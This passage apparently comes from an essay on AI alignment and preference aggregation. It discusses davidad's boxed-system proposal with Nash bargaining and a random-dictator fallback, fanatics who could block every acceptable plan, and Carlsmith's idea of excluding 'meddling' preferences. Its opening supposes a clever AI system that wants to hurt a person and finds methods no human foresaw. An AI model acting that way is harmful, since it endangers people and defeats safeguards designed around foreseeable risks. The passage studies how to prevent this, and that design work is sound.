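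Closing such gaps one by one can't reliably protect Steve, because a clever AI system that wants to hurt him will probably think of methods that no human has foreseen. The protection would have to come earlier, when the system acquires its preferences about him. A commenter on *A list of core AI safety problems* therefore wants each person to have meaningful influence over the preferences an AI system adopts about her, and considers this necessary but not sufficient for safety.

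davidad's boxed system isn't supposed to care about Steve either way. It searches for plans that meet the criteria. But some of the people whose wishes go into those plans may hate him. davidad would combine their wishes with Nash's bargaining solution, and his disagreement point is a "random dictator", meaning that chance selects one person to decide. The commenter objects that a few fanatics could dominate such a negotiation. Suppose one person in 1,000 would use the AI system to inflict 5,000 units of suffering on everyone else. The chance of being under that dictator lowers each other person's fallback by 5 units, and people might agree to quite unpleasant terms to avoid it.

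The reply, apparently from davidad, is that the dictator could choose only among plans that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. This sets an explicit baseline and rules out torturing Steve. But it would also let a slave owner veto abolition if he expected to keep his slaves in a world without superintelligence.

The commenter then imagines two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff, who disagree about who is a heretic but between them condemn everybody. Each considers the world worse if it contains an AI system that lets heretics go unpunished. Any plan that spares people therefore makes Gregg or Jeff worse off by his own standards. Two such fanatics among billions of people are enough to leave no acceptable plan.

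Carlsmith's essay suggests a solution, though he doesn't discuss this case. He calls a preference "meddling" if it concerns what other people do within the space that is properly theirs. If the negotiation ignored meddling preferences, Gregg's wish to see Jeff punished would no longer count, and some plans could again make everyone better off. This is an advantage of thinking in terms of boundaries.

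What Steve wants for his daughter also concerns someone else's life, so a rule that excludes Gregg's hatred because it reaches outside his own boundary must also exclude Steve's love. Designers could count love and exclude hatred, but then they would be judging which preferences are good. They could instead protect the new minds for their own sake, regardless of Steve's feelings. That seems right to me, but they would again have to decide which minds count.
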